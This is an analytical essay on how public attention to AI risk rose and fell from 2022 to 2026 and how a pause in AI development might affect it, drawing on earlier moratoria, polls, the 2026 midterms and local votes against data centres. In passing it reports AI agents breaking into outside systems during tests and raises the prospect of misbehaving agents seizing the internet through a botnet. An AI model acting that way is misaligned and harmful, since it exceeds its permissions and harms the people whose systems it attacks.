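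An end date can bring people back to a subject. The Cambridge council had to meet in January 1977 because its ban was running out, though the end date did not ensure that the ban ended on time. The EU moratorium had no end date but stayed in the news because companies and foreign governments kept challenging it.

The timing of the decision may matter more. In Cambridge and Britain, the main vote or ruling came at the end of the pause, so anyone who wanted to influence it had a reason to stay involved. The Senate voted on the test ban at the beginning, so afterwards citizens who feared nuclear weapons had no particular date to prepare for and nothing obvious to ask their senators to do.

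Opponents can help a campaign by keeping the argument going. American military leaders supported the test ban on the understanding that underground testing would continue. Their support helped the treaty through the Senate, but it also meant that the people most likely to attack the treaty in public didn't do so. SANE had grown by arguing against the tests. In 1964 it had to persuade people to worry about explosions they couldn't see and that the treaty allowed.

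None of the three features guarantees attention. The 1958 moratorium had opponents but no public vote, and after a year it no longer had an end date, yet fear of nuclear war remained high throughout. The Swiss ban has had fixed dates and repeated votes, but these alone don't show that Swiss voters think about GM crops very often.

### Why three technologies cannot establish a rule

A pause may or may not have an end date, a decision and an opponent, which makes eight possible combinations. Three technologies can cover at most three of these, and even the seven pauses in the table could cover at most seven. The seven pauses are also not independent, because Britain's took place inside the European one, and the people who welcomed the test ban remembered the moratorium.

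Public attention may also have caused these features rather than resulted from them. Cambridge's council held a vote because residents were already upset. The British government paid for a national debate because GM crops were already controversial. A pause that few people cared about would probably have had no hearings, debate or organised opponents, so these cases don't show that adding a hearing to such a pause would make people interested.

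The choice of cases also makes pauses look better at holding attention than they usually are. Historians write about pauses that caused an argument. Companies and laboratories must have delayed many other risky projects that hardly anyone noticed, and those cases are missing from the comparison.

The evidence on attention is also uneven. For nuclear weapons there are national polls, though their questions may have differed. The evidence is crowded rooms for Cambridge, feedback forms for GM Nation, and mostly the dates of votes for Switzerland. Researchers can't compare these on one scale, so they can't say which pause held attention longest.

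Finally, the technologies posed very different dangers. People could picture a nuclear explosion because they had seen photographs of one, and they could avoid GM food by reading labels, but they could neither picture nor avoid an invisible microbe that might never escape. To find out whether a deadline or a final vote keeps people interested, researchers would need to study many more pauses, including forgotten ones, and compare answers to the same poll question from before, during and after each.

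## How attention to AI risk has moved since 2022

Researchers have to combine news counts, search data and polls that cover different periods to follow attention to AI risk. Many of these measure attention to AI in general rather than to its dangers. Together they suggest that attention to AI rose sharply at the end of 2022, followed by a burst of warnings about catastrophe in 2023, a quieter period, and a much larger surge in 2026.

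### ChatGPT and the rise in news coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counts articles about AI on news sites before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The number rose clearly around that date, in the same pattern as Google searches. Some sites had hardly covered AI before. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of those on MSN came from the first six months of the study period. BuzzFeed had already written more about AI, and its coverage roughly tripled.

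*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, found that most articles about AI made no argument about risk. From January 2023, articles on short-term risks increased the most, while those on long-term risks, such as losing control of AI, increased only modestly.

Reports of actual harm also increased. The OECD, which monitors AI incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm), noted in a post that incidents involving generative AI had grown rapidly since November 2022.

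The OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards partly measures attention. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The count could rise because AI was doing more harm or because editors had become keener to report it. If editors lost interest during a slowdown, the count would fall even if the harm continued.

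*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises. For example, if privacy made up 20 of 100 reports in one year and 30 of 300 in the next, its share would fall from 20% to 10%.

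### The Dutch search for a moral panic

A moral panic is a period of intense public alarm that exaggerates a threat. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) looked for one in the Netherlands in the months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers collected 2,056 articles from January to October 2023 that mentioned ChatGPT, and surveyed the same people four times over that period. The first survey had 1,212 usable responses and the last had 750.

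People heard about ChatGPT quickly. By January or February, 56% knew of it. Of those who did not, 38% had heard of it by the next survey round. Another 39% of those still unaware had heard of it by the summer, and 28% of the rest by the autumn. With no dropouts, these rates would bring awareness to about 88%. The researchers removed anyone who claimed to have heard of ChatGPT and later denied it, because some of them may have been trying to skip questions. The study therefore could not have detected forgetting.

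News coverage helped people learn about ChatGPT. With other differences held constant, the researchers' model predicted that 54% of people with high exposure to ChatGPT stories would hear of it between survey rounds, compared with 45% of people with low exposure. Coverage rose at first, then gradually declined to slightly below its starting level.

Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a moral panic. The overall tone of the articles stayed about the same. Over the year, respondents came to expect ChatGPT to have slightly less influence on society, and they viewed that influence slightly more positively. People who saw more negative coverage did not become detectably more negative themselves.

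This fits Cohen's remark that the press has more influence over what people think about than over what they think. But the study is weak evidence about fear of catastrophe. Respondents rated whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and someone who found the chatbot useful but feared its successors could have given it a good rating. The researchers also translated sentences that named ChatGPT into English and used a computer model to judge the tone of each one separately. This method would have missed a warning about AI in general in the next sentence.

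### The warnings of 2023 and the quieter years

Warnings about catastrophe reached a wide audience in the spring of 2023. In March, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. It eventually received more than 30,000 signatures. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google to speak freely about the risks. The same month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading researchers and executives, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

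*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) calls that statement the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to AI's risks. But it finds little strong evidence that such warnings have made the public more interested in regulating AI, and doubts that talking about extinction will build a movement.

Governments then shifted their focus away from AI safety. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but when France hosted a successor in February 2025, it was called the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

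By March 2026, some people following the debate about AI risk thought the public had lost interest in it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse* (2026) recalls the letters and warnings of 2023 and then says "we moved on". People had started using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties.

That impression was not based on a count, and the search data do not support it very well. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes steady growth in Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" during 2025. Searches also jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August, and returned to their earlier trend the next day. A European Commission consultation on AI rules, suggested as one cause, opened on 6 June, a day after the jump. Because the rise started and stopped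 so abruptly, it might have come from automated searches or a change in Google's data, and it is not reliable evidence of eight weeks of public worry.

*AI anxiety surges among Americans in 2025* (2025) reports a Cybernews and nexos.ai analysis of Google Trends data from January to October 2025. Americans searched more often about control and regulation than about losing jobs. This may overstate their worry about control, because the keywords included phrases such as "is ai legal", which a shop owner might type before using a chatbot to write advertisements.

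The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, has a more direct measure. It asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without suggesting any. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. It reached 24% in the latest survey, according to Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

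With samples of 300, chance could easily produce the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the whole rise from 7% to 24%. Otto calls his method rough, and the participants were paid volunteers from an online panel. The question also mentions extinction, so it measures whether people connect AI with extinction, not how often they think about it. Still, the share seems to have grown after the letters of 2023 left the news. People may have talked less about catastrophe while more of them learned that experts feared it.

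### The surge of 2026

Three safety researchers who resigned from AI companies posted similar warnings on X between 2024 and 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared how many views the warnings received.

| Researcher and company | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
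| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

X counts a view each time it displays a post, whether or not anyone reads it, so one person can account for several. The counts also cover different lengths of time. But Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, and these problems probably don't explain a gap that large.

Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI behave as intended, then publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Researchers had exchanged such estimates for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic as millions of people discovering this for the first time.

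Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg found no such immediate bipartisan response to the earlier warnings.

One of his two explanations for the difference is that Americans had already turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Several polling series show opinion shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that data centres would raise electricity rates. People who were already angry with the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst about it. Axios also notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs and power bills long before the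 talk of extinction.

The other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and more people hear it. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience for Coxon's post is not evidence that he was right. A small accident, such as which accounts shared the post first, could explain much of the audience's size.

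The events of the summer probably contributed too. AI agents had broken into outside systems in July, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of pacing development. Sharma's warning in February did not follow any such event. The break-ins, the anger over data centres and the resignation came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

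Attention had spread beyond X by the middle of September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Of those polled, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That figure is probably too high, since people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. It also comes from a period of heavy coverage, within about a week of Amodei's first essay.

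### Concern before and during the surge

Concern about AI was already high in the quieter period. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Eight in ten preferred careful development over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

Attention surged nine months later, but concern rose little, if at all. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but the September poll had a margin of error of three points, so the rise may be due to chance. Only 11% thought the impact was positive.

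In October, Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% of voters thought AI could threaten humankind, about the same as in August 2025. Small differences in wording, or between voters and all adults, could hide a change of a few points, but they would be less likely to hide a very large rise in fear of catastrophe.

The polls show that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing it would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and nearly a third were unsure or gave no answer. In an autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The two polls measure different things, since a person can think AI is moving too fast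 and still oppose a particular slowdown because of its drawbacks.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) shows how this conflict can occur in one person's views. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans, and an even larger majority worried that people would use models to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and that it could lead to medical breakthroughs.

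Slowing AI development while staying ahead of China requires either a large lead or a slowdown in China too. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important, and 23% said staying ahead was. The choice was still easy, because the pollsters did not say what falling behind would mean. In Yankelovich's terms, many respondents had probably discovered some of the choices without working through them.

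The issue had not become strongly partisan by the autumn. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle it. About eight in ten wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told reporters his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the killer robots of the film *The Terminator*, but said he had no way of controlling what happened.

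### Why 23% and 1% can both be right

Polls on the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026 differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure in a webinar (described in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

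Most of the gap comes from how the questions were asked. Voters in the exit poll rated the issue by itself, whereas Cygnal's figure is the share who put AI ahead of every other issue.

Suppose 100 people vote, and 23 of them say that data centres and the cost of living were both crucial. If a pollster then asks for the single most important issue, 22 of those 23 might choose the cost of living and one might choose AI. The figure would drop from 23% to 1%, even though everyone answered honestly and nobody changed their mind.

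The rating format let voters call more than one issue a major factor, and other answers from election day show that most did. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, about the same as for the cost of living. If both figures were exactly 90%, at least 80% of voters called both issues major factors. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

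Polls before the election followed the same pattern. They are described by the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation.

| What voters had to do | Poll | Result for AI and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how much the issue affected their vote | NBC News exit poll | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| Rate the importance of 11 issues | Gallup, before the election | 10th of 11, ahead of climate change |
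| Name the most important issue in their vote | New York Times/Siena, October | Under 1% |
| Say what drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% |

*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in late October. Hilgartner and Bosk would expect issues like these to take up most of the available space. Very few voters put AI first, but that doesn't prove people had stopped thinking about it.

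The 1% figure is the better guide to attention, but the 23% is more useful to a politician who wants to know how many voters might respond to a campaign about AI risk. Cygnal's respondents, for example, put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning.

Neither figure separates fear of catastrophe from other complaints. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the NBC question as covering "AI and data centers", so voters could have answered "crucial" because of higher electricity bills or because they feared human extinction.

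The figures also don't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by survey researchers who polled 1,000 adults in August, found that 48% of opponents of data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some voters choose a candidate first and then adopt the candidate's views, and many Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centres.

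### What the local votes were about

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio, and the side that opposed development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Early counts differed because trackers included different measures and some results were still coming in. All six measures that voters decided earlier in the year had also favoured limits, according to Ballotpedia (2026), a nonprofit that collects election information.

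*From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026) describes Harwood, North Dakota, as the only place that approved data centres, but Harwood's voters only rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. Some of them may simply have disliked the paperwork, so the result was not really a victory for the industry.

The 40 measures varied in severity. Some banned data centres outright or for a fixed period, while others limited energy use, required a public vote before construction or only advised officials to act. People in towns with no planned data centre mostly had nothing to vote on, so the results come from places that were already debating the issue. National polls suggest that voters elsewhere would have leaned the same way, but by smaller margins. In the NBC exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

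Most of the reasons people gave for their views on data centres were local. In the August survey reported by Talking Points Memo, which let people answer in their own words, 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another common answer, at 13%, was broad distrust of AI or its companies, and some of that distrust would have been about jobs or privacy. The magazine Governing reports that voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June after residents complained of noise, air pollution and electricity rates. The developer had already withdrawn, and nobody formally campaigned against the ban.

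The votes might still express a wider unease about AI that people find easier to express as a complaint about noise. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres near them, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

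People who think AI is bad for society can vote to keep a data centre out of their town, even though they can't vote on whether Anthropic trains its next model. The link between disliking AI and opposing data centres doesn't show which came first, though. Someone whose power bill has doubled may decide that AI is bad for society because of the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safer AI, told reporters that data centres represented voters' fear of losing their jobs, along with rising energy prices and the influence of big technology companies, but he did not include extinction.

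Limits on data centres would also be a poor way to prevent a catastrophe. A company that can't build in one Ohio county can build in the next or abroad, and Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia after the votes, according to Cato. Enough local bans could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but voters who wanted safer models would have more reason to ask for safety tests. The 40 victories are strong evidence that people near proposed data centres dislike them, but weak evidence of how many people worry about losing control of AI.

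### After the election

There was reason to expect attention to fall after 3 November, because candidates had stopped advertising and the local measures had been decided. But Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress, and Sanders was using the local results to argue for a national ban on new data centres, so attention could also last. At the end of the month, Anthropic's delay gave reporters something new to write about.

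Cygnal asked people after the election what had driven their vote, so its survey can't show whether they were still following the subject. The simplest test would be to ask a similar sample whether they had followed the news of Anthropic's delay, using the same wording as the Reuters/Ipsos question from September. A fall from 69% to 40% would be good evidence of fading attention, but not necessarily of lost interest in AI risk, since a delay at one company is a smaller story than several executives asking for a slowdown at once.

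August is a better baseline than September for November's count of news stories, because an unusually large burst of attention in September would make almost any later month look like a collapse.

### Where AI risk stands in Downs's cycle

Before ChatGPT, AI risk fitted Downs's pre-problem stage well. Some experts were alarmed and most people had never thought about it.

The events of 2023 are harder to place in Downs's cycle. Most people were probably still in the pre-problem stage, and the warnings reached a minority. The Dutch survey found no growing alarm among the public, and in the American surveys only 12% to 15% of people thought of AI when asked about extinction. The events could also be read as a small cycle in which experts raised the alarm, governments began to worry about the economic opportunities they might lose, and the subject faded. This resembles Downs's account, except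 that the concern about cost came mainly from governments rather than the public.

By September 2026, Americans had entered the stage of alarmed discovery. Attention had risen suddenly after a series of dramatic events, and politicians from both sides had taken up the issue. But the "euphoric enthusiasm" that Downs expected was missing. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and in the AP-NORC poll large numbers trusted neither party. Americans seem to have had very little confidence from the start that anyone would solve the problem.

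There were also early signs of the third stage, in which people realize what they would have to give up. CBS News found that people wanted to slow AI but keep its medical benefits and stay ahead of China, so they knew a slowdown might have drawbacks. But few had given anything up yet. People who voted against data centres could still use chatbots, though their towns may have lost some tax revenue.

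Data centres should be placed separately in the issue-attention cycle. They affect people through monthly bills and constant noise, so they don't meet Downs's condition that most of those affected can forget about the problem. The new bans will also outlast the campaigns for them. An organiser in Monterey Park pointed out that future city councils could not overturn the city's ban. Attention to data centres could therefore remain high while attention to catastrophic AI risk falls, and a poll that combined the two would hide the difference.

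The evidence that attention rose is much stronger than the evidence for which stage of the cycle it has reached. View counts, politicians' reactions and the 69% who followed the slowdown news all suggest that far more people were paying attention in September 2026 than in the spring. But no single measure covers the whole period, and most of the polls are American. The judgement that attention is in the second stage and moving towards the third is based on a few questions that pollsters wrote for other purposes.

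Nobody can tell during a surge of attention whether it has peaked. In March 2026, six months before Coxon's post, someone who read that the public had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse could reasonably have placed the issue in the last stage of Downs's cycle.

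## How a pause would act on attention to AI risk

The polls and votes of 2026 show how people reacted to AI while it was advancing quickly, but not how they would react to a slowdown. A long pause would remove some of the news that keeps people interested and create other news. Predictions that attention would fade and predictions that it would last both depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong.

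### The case that attention would fade

A pause should give reporters fewer new models and accidents to cover, though how many fewer depends on what the companies stop doing. Anthropic's delay affects training, so its products keep appearing. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, instead suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, though he thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. People would then see fewer new products while companies went on building more powerful models in private, so attention could fall even as the danger grew.

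It is harder to predict how a pause would affect news of accidents. Suppose news outlets report ten AI accidents a month, four during work on new models and six involving models already in public use. Stopping all work on new models would prevent only the first four. But the break-ins that alarmed people in 2026 happened during tests, so those four might account for most of the coverage. A pause for safety work could also bring more testing, and Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents, so the public might at first hear about more accidents even if fewer were happening.

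People may also relax once somebody acts. *Is It Time for a Pause?* (2023), a blog post about that year's open letter, raised this worry about the six-month pause the letter asked for. The blogger was unsure whether a small step would help everyone recognise the problem and prepare for larger steps, or mislead people about how much a solution would take.

An announcement can reassure people only if they trust whoever makes it. In September 2026, days after several chief executives had called for a slower pace, most Americans still worried that AI companies were doing too little. A pause would probably reassure people only slightly at first, and more if months passed without a serious accident.

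Downs expected people to lose interest in a problem when they learned what they would have to give up to solve it. People in a pandemic lockdown knew every day that they couldn't see their friends, but a pause in AI training would withhold benefits they never had. A woman with an incurable disease might wait longer for a treatment, but she would never know that a model nobody trained could have found it.

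Most people would be more likely to notice a financial cost. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round to expand its infrastructure. If investors stopped expecting rapid progress, share prices could fall and reduce the value of pension savings. People might then demand an end to the pause, which would keep the pause in the news.

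The longer a pause lasts, the more likely it is that another issue will push AI out of the news. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month of an event big enough to do this, whether or not it is related to the pause. The chance of at least one such event is then about 7% over six weeks, 46% over a year and 84% over three years.

Finally, AI companies would keep paying lobbyists after most people stopped following the subject. Lobbying makes a loss of attention more harmful, though it doesn't reduce attention by itself. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News reports that one of the company's top lobbyists then publicly promised to revise it, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws.

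UA.News also reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok argues against the charge that Anthropic is writing rules to protect itself from competitors. He says companies usually capture regulation slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public. His argument is convincing as long as people are paying attention, but a year into a quiet pause, a similar draft might get no reaction.

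### The case that attention would last

A pause can itself make news, especially if powerful people disagree about it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, describes the reaction to Amodei's first essay. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported him. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development, and some readers thought it was marketing for Anthropic's share listing.

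Critics who wanted much more were also unhappy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks the driver needs to stop. After the first essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50. After the second, he revised that to 85.

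An argument between people who read long essays about AI won't keep everyone else interested for a year. Reporters would need new developments to keep covering it, such as a lawsuit, a broken promise or a vote in Congress. Coverage would probably end if the opponents of a pause gave up or the critics kept making the same complaint.

Somebody also has to decide when a pause ends, and that decision is more likely to hold public attention if its outcome is uncertain and the public can influence it. Anthropic, for example, will have to decide in January whether its security is good enough to start training, but the decision is the company's alone, so people who care about it can do little except complain. The repeated renewals of Switzerland's ban on GM crops may have become too routine to hold attention.

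A pause would give campaign groups time to recruit members, hire staff and get to know legislators. Donations tend to arrive while people are alarmed, but groups have to keep paying salaries afterwards. A group that hired 20 people in September 2026 might have to dismiss half of them a year later. Public attention could help these groups survive a long pause only if they used it to sign up regular donors or members before it faded. Companies could use the same months to hire more lobbyists.

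During a pause, models already in use would still affect people's jobs, electricity bills and computer security. In June 2026, Amodei described public hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, much of that hostility would remain even if the next model were delayed, because employers would still be finding uses for the existing ones.

This would keep people interested in AI, but not necessarily in the risk of losing control of it. Some campaigners hope to start with worries such as unemployment and mental health, and then persuade people to think about catastrophe. Cyberattacks may be easier to connect to catastrophe, since a break-in by today's models gives people some idea of what stronger ones could do.

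Some supporters of an early pause argue that doing something once makes it easier to repeat, so a first pause might also make people more willing to support a second. Many people think nobody can control the speed of AI development, and a successful pause would show them otherwise. Governments would also learn how to check that companies were complying.

The pandemic is a partial counterexample. Governments learned how to run lockdowns, but many people came to resent them. An AI pause would disturb daily life much less, but people wouldn't see the harm it prevented. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a large group of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If a pause prevented that, many people might decide he had exaggerated. A first pause makes a second easier only if people believe afterwards that the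 first was worthwhile.

### Disagreements among people who want a slowdown

Some campaigners think political will is scarcer than ideas for making AI safer. In their view, companies already know of many useful precautions they don't take, and a burst of attention creates only a short period in which governments might require these precautions. They want to use that time to persuade a few hundred officials, legislators and journalists. They don't expect one meeting to change a minister's mind, so they want each minister to hear the same warning from several independent people.

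If they are right, public attention matters less than how many important people understand the problem before the opportunity to act passes. But ministers have many other priorities, and they are more likely to keep taking meetings about AI if voters are asking about it too.

Others who favour strict rules think "pause" is bad politics because people protest more readily to protect something they already care about than to support an abstract policy. They would rather demand that companies prove a model is safe before selling it. Defenders of the word reply that it is easy to remember and that a radical demand can make strict regulation look moderate. The two demands could lead to the same result, since a company that can't prove its model is safe would have to stop.

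More attention could speed up AI development. One argument is that a government with little interest in advanced AI might still slow it down because voters are worried about jobs. If officials came to see AI as a possible source of overwhelming military power, they might race to build it before China does. They would choose restraint only if they also understood that both countries might be unable to control it. The argument assumes that officials would notice the military advantage before the danger, but they could learn about the danger first from news coverage of accidents.

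The effect would also depend on the kind of accident. A cyberattack blamed on terrorists or Chinese hackers could strengthen the argument for building better American AI as a defence. An accident in which AI agents clearly acted against their developers' wishes would be more likely to increase support for slowing down.

People also disagree about how long a slowdown should last. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. An answer would separate the fear of losing a race from the belief that AI's benefits justify the risk, and voters would need to know which of these they were being asked to accept.

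*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a brief pause would be much better than an indefinite one, which would probably do more harm than good. It divides moratoriums into those that end quickly, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, and those that later become indefinite bans in law. The European moratorium on GM crops doesn't fit either group well, since it lasted more than five years and then ended. A pause could therefore last several years, which is long enough for public attention to rise and fall.

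### Four kinds of slowdown

Attention would probably follow a different path in each of four kinds of slowdown. The predictions in this table are judgements based on the arguments above and on earlier pauses, and nobody has tested them on AI.

| Kind of slowdown | At the start | In the middle | Towards the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's delay of weeks | A few days of news | Low | A small rise if the company extends it |
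| A legal pause with a fixed term | High, because of the debate over the law | Low unless something goes wrong | Rises before the expiry date |
| An open-ended pause with conditions | High, for the same reason | Low, with short rises during disputes | Hard to predict, since there is no date |
| A gradual speed limit | Moderate | Follows new models and accidents | No clear end |

A company's delay is the easiest case to predict. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 other employees and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. This work may make the next model much safer, but software repairs give television reporters little to cover.

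If a legal pause has a fixed end date, people know when the issue will need their attention again. Suppose Congress banned the training of more powerful models for 12 months. Attention would probably be highest while Congress debated the ban, then fall as people felt the government had done what they wanted. It should rise again in the last two or three months, as companies prepared to restart training and both sides campaigned over an extension. The second rise could be much smaller than the first if people no longer felt threatened.

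An open-ended pause would last until companies met certain conditions. OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. According to UA.News, they proposed an adjustable limit on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. Before moving up a level, a company would have to prove it had dealt with the risks of that level. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing.

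Few voters could judge whether a company had passed such a test. OpenAI also proposed tracking models' ability using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. Specialists would probably argue about details like this for years while almost everyone else stopped following. An evaluator who publicly accused a company of cheating could revive public interest for a while.

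A gradual speed limit may be the hardest slowdown for people to notice. Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast". In an early version of such a limit, Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to develop more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

The total delay could still be long. Häggström guesses optimistically that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the level of AI that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies could do other useful work while they waited.

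Even 18 months of delay would come as six separate waits of up to three months each, with new models still coming out in between. No single day would mark the beginning or end of the slowdown. People would go on hearing about AI, but few would know that a speed limit existed. Whether they thought about the risks would depend mostly on accidents, as it does without a limit.

### The White House accord and the state laws

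Government action in 2026 may already have reassured some people. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

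A signing ceremony with the president is the kind of symbol that Edelman thought could calm people even if little changed. There is no clear sign that the accord calmed people. In October, voters were about as likely to think AI could threaten humankind as they had been the year before, although the pollsters didn't ask whether the accord had made voters want less regulation.

The accord could also have lasting effects, since auditors and board committees may keep working after the public has forgotten the ceremony. An auditor who finds a problem could prompt new news coverage. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. The best evidence that the accord mattered would be a company delaying a profitable model because its auditor objected.

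State laws are a more durable result of public attention, because the duties they impose continue after interest fades. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei says such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that legislators can later write better-targeted rules.

If Congress passed a weak national law that overrode stronger state laws, voters might think the problem had been solved even though companies would have fewer obligations. The override is another part of a bill that few people would notice unless a campaign group pointed it out. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The blogger thezvi agrees and would let federal law override state law only on the specific points it covers.

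### Why the pauses of 2026 are poor tests

The pauses in 2026 were too short to show which prediction is right. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and attention can easily last that long. Under both predictions, there would be a lot of news when a company announces a pause and less a few weeks later. They differ on what would happen after six months or a year.

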